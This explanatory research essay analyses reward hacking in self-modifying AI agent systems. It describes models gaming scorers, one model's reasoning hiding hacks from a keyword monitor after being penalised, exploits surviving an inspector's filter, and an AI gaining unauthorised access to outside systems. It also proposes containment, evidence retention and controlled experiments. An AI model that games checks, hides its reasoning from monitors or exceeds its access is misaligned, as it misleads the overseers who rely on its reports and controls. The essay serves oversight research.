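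Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and, given the 26% increase, 126 at the end. The number of hacks it did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported an improvement even though hacking had become more common.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely reason the model mentioned hacks less and less in the other run. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, since models can learn more hacks during training for other reasons.

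Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning than any current model, according to a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model. Researchers who rely on written reasoning should measure this ability before trusting a log with no suspicious words in it, although a model that has the ability doesn't necessarily use it to hide anything.

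A self-modifying system could develop the same problem without any retraining. If a developer rejected every version whose notes described a loophole, versions whose scaffolds produced shorter or vaguer notes would survive more often, and their descendants would inherit the code and prompts responsible. In Ganesan's campaigns, agents disclosed two of the four loopholes. Punishing those disclosures would be a mistake, because the developer can fix the scorer and has no easier way to learn about its flaws. A developer can correct the score and ignore the notes when deciding which versions to keep.

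### Removing offenders leaves the harder cases

Excluding flagged versions from breeding, as Vesper does, protects later generations from exploits that the inspector recognises. It can also make the remaining exploits harder to find, even if no agent is trying to hide anything.

In a hypothetical archive of 1,000 programs, 200 contain an exploit. The inspector catches 90% of the 100 that return an impossible score, but only 10% of the 100 that slightly misreport their inputs.

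| | Impossible scores | Misreported inputs | Total exploits | Misreported inputs as a share of exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| After one round | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 81 | 82 | 99% |

One round halves the number of exploits, and 90% of the survivors misreport their inputs. In general, if $a_i$ programs use exploit $i$ and the inspector catches a fraction $c_i$ of them, the exploit's share of the survivors is

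$$\frac{a_i(1-c_i)}{\sum_j a_j(1-c_j)}$$

The table assumes that the inspector has a fresh chance to catch each program in the second round. Even so, its detection rate falls from 50% in the first round (100 of 200 exploits) to 18% in the second (18 of the remaining 100). If a developer then audited 80 independent agents from a filtered population like this one and found nothing, the upper bound on the rate of exploits would be about 20%, rather than the 7.4% that a detection rate of 50% would give. An inspector that always reaches the same verdict on the same program would catch nothing in the second round.

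Filtering has left fewer programs that misreport their inputs and created no new exploits here, so the developer is better off. Whether these programs become more common later depends on how the system fills the 100 empty places. If every survivor is equally likely to be copied, the archive ends up with 100 of them, the same number as at the start. If misreporting also raises the score, they fill more than their share of the places and become more common.

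Something very similar happened to Charles Ofria, who studies evolution with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves inside a computer. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues tell the story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first released in 2018. Clune later became one of DGM's senior authors.

Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, without the organisms also evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while, then began to rise again.

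The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore passed the test and copied themselves quickly everywhere else. Ofria changed the test inputs to match the random ones in the normal environment. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms then evolved to perform those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had about an even chance of passing the test, and could still outpace its competitors afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each lineage during the run and removing organisms that became faster than their ancestors.

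These organisms did not understand the test. Random mutation produced some that behaved differently under test conditions, and the filter deleted their competitors. The same could happen in an archive of AI agents, though a language model may find a way around the test much sooner because it can read code and reason about how the test works. But DGM-style runs are short compared with digital evolution, so a filter has fewer generations in which to produce this effect by chance.

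Vesper's published runs can't show whether its filter has this effect. Ishibashi and colleagues used the inexpensive GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini as the inspector in every filtered run, even when the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs. A weaker inspector might miss the exploits that only a stronger model can devise. The researchers also ran the search with the inspector turned off, but didn't count the exploits in those runs. They still could, because Vesper stores each program as a git branch. Ideally, people or a stronger model would do the counting, because any exploit the inspector can't recognise would be missing from its counts for both the filtered and unfiltered runs.

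### How to keep the evidence

Developers can often contain an agent and still observe it. If a firewall refuses a connection, the system can record the address, the time, the agent's last commands and its position in the lineage. If an inspector flags a version, the system can set that version's chance of becoming a parent to zero and keep its code, prompts, logs and score. The version then produces no further descendants, but researchers can still study it and all its ancestors. Storing code and text costs very little compared with running the agents.

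Zhang and colleagues propose exploring a component that agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. It could freeze a suspicious version for study instead of deleting it, and keep the record where the agents can't change it.

Setting a version's chance of selection to zero does not remove all its influence. In Ganesan's Infinity Machine, each agent receives a named strategy, such as "aggressive rewrite" or "exhaustive small case". The kernel chooses among them with a bandit algorithm, which favours strategies that have worked while occasionally trying the others. A strategy gets credit when a solution beats its parent's public score. If a solution does so by gaming the scorer, the kernel will use that strategy more often, even if Ganesan later discards the solution. A good result also raises the confidence assigned to the playbook lessons the agent consulted.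 To undo the exploit's influence, Ganesan would also have to correct the strategy's credit and the confidence assigned to those lessons.

Agents can also learn from stored versions they aren't descended from. Vesper's inspector flagged GPT-5.2-Codex's programs about twice as often when agents could search a database of earlier attempts. The agents may have been picking up exploits from one another, but Ishibashi and colleagues say that only programs that pass inspection enter the database, so agents could only have learned exploits the inspector had missed. With two runs in each condition, the difference could also be chance. In any case, a developer who keeps flagged versions should store them where working agents can't read them and learn their exploits.

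By keeping a flagged version frozen, a researcher can see what it did, but not what its descendants would have done. To find out, the researcher could copy it into a second archive with its own sandbox and let it reproduce there. Nothing from the second archive should return to the main one, including strategies, lessons and shared memory. The second archive needs the strictest containment because it selects agents for a behaviour that the developer doesn't want anywhere else.

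Anthropic makes a similar division between training and testing. After Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, the company renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour. It also added tests that make such behaviour more likely to appear, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the rules. The exercise can reveal that a model would break the rules, without rewarding that behaviour in training. A self-modifying system could likewise give agents impossible tasks and leave the results out of parent selection.

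### Runs that would measure the effect

A researcher can measure what a safeguard suppresses by running the same system with and without it. Both sets of runs should use the same starting agent, foundation model, tasks and budget. They should also have the same strict containment and record of commands kept outside the system, so that removing the safeguard doesn't make the experiment dangerous or change what the researcher can see.

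| Safeguard | Runs with it | Runs without it | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network connection | The container refuses every request | An imitation internet inside the sandbox answers requests | Requests for forbidden addresses, and what agents do with the replies |
| Hidden checker | Agents can't read the checking code | Agents can read it but not edit it | Attempted and successful hacks, and how many agents inspect the checker |
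| Instruction to make general improvements | The prompt includes the instruction | The prompt leaves it out | Edits that help only with particular tasks |
| Exclusion of flagged versions | Flagged versions can't become parents | Flagged versions can become parents in a sealed archive | Exploits of each type, including those the inspector missed |

After the runs, reviewers should examine agents from both sets without knowing which had the safeguard. Planting violations would show how often the reviewers miss one. When comparing flagged versions, the reviewers should not rely on the inspector that did the filtering.

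Researchers need to count attempts and successes separately. If agents attack a hidden checker as often as a visible one but succeed less, hiding it has protected the score, and researchers can still study the behaviour. If agents make fewer attempts, hiding the checker has suppressed the behaviour. If fewer agents mention an exploit in their notes but the commands that carry it out are just as common, that would suggest a problem like Google's.

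One run of each kind would prove very little, because small early differences can grow. Sheth and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to isolate the effect of changing one condition in an open-ended system. For example, DGM's agents 6 and 24 both came from a request for finer-grained file editing, but one solved 23.3% of its tasks and the other 40.5%. If either had appeared in only one of two runs, the later generations could have differed for reasons unrelated to any safeguard.

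Suppose a researcher does $m$ runs with the safeguard and $m$ without, and every run without it contains more hacking than every run with it. If the safeguard really had no effect and there were no ties, the chance of such a clean separation in that direction would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{2m}{m}}$$

With two runs of each kind, as in Vesper, the chance is one in six, so even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence. The chance falls to one in 20 with three runs of each kind and one in 252 with five.

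Ten full-sized DGM runs would cost about $220,000 at the original price. A cheaper version could test each agent on only three tasks, as the hallucination experiment did. At the main run's cost of about $5.80 per task, testing 150 agents this way would cost roughly $2,600. Ten such runs, five with the checker visible and five with it hidden, would cost about $26,000, plus the cost of writing the modifications.

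An experiment without evolution would cost even less to run. A researcher could have one agent modify itself several hundred times from the same starting point, and let it read the checker in half the attempts. The attempts would not inherit code from one another, so each would count as a separate observation, and the researcher could estimate how much seeing the checker changes the rate of hacking. This experiment would not show how hacks spread through an archive. To study that, the researcher could start several longer runs from the same saved archive and randomly choose which ones keep the safeguard.
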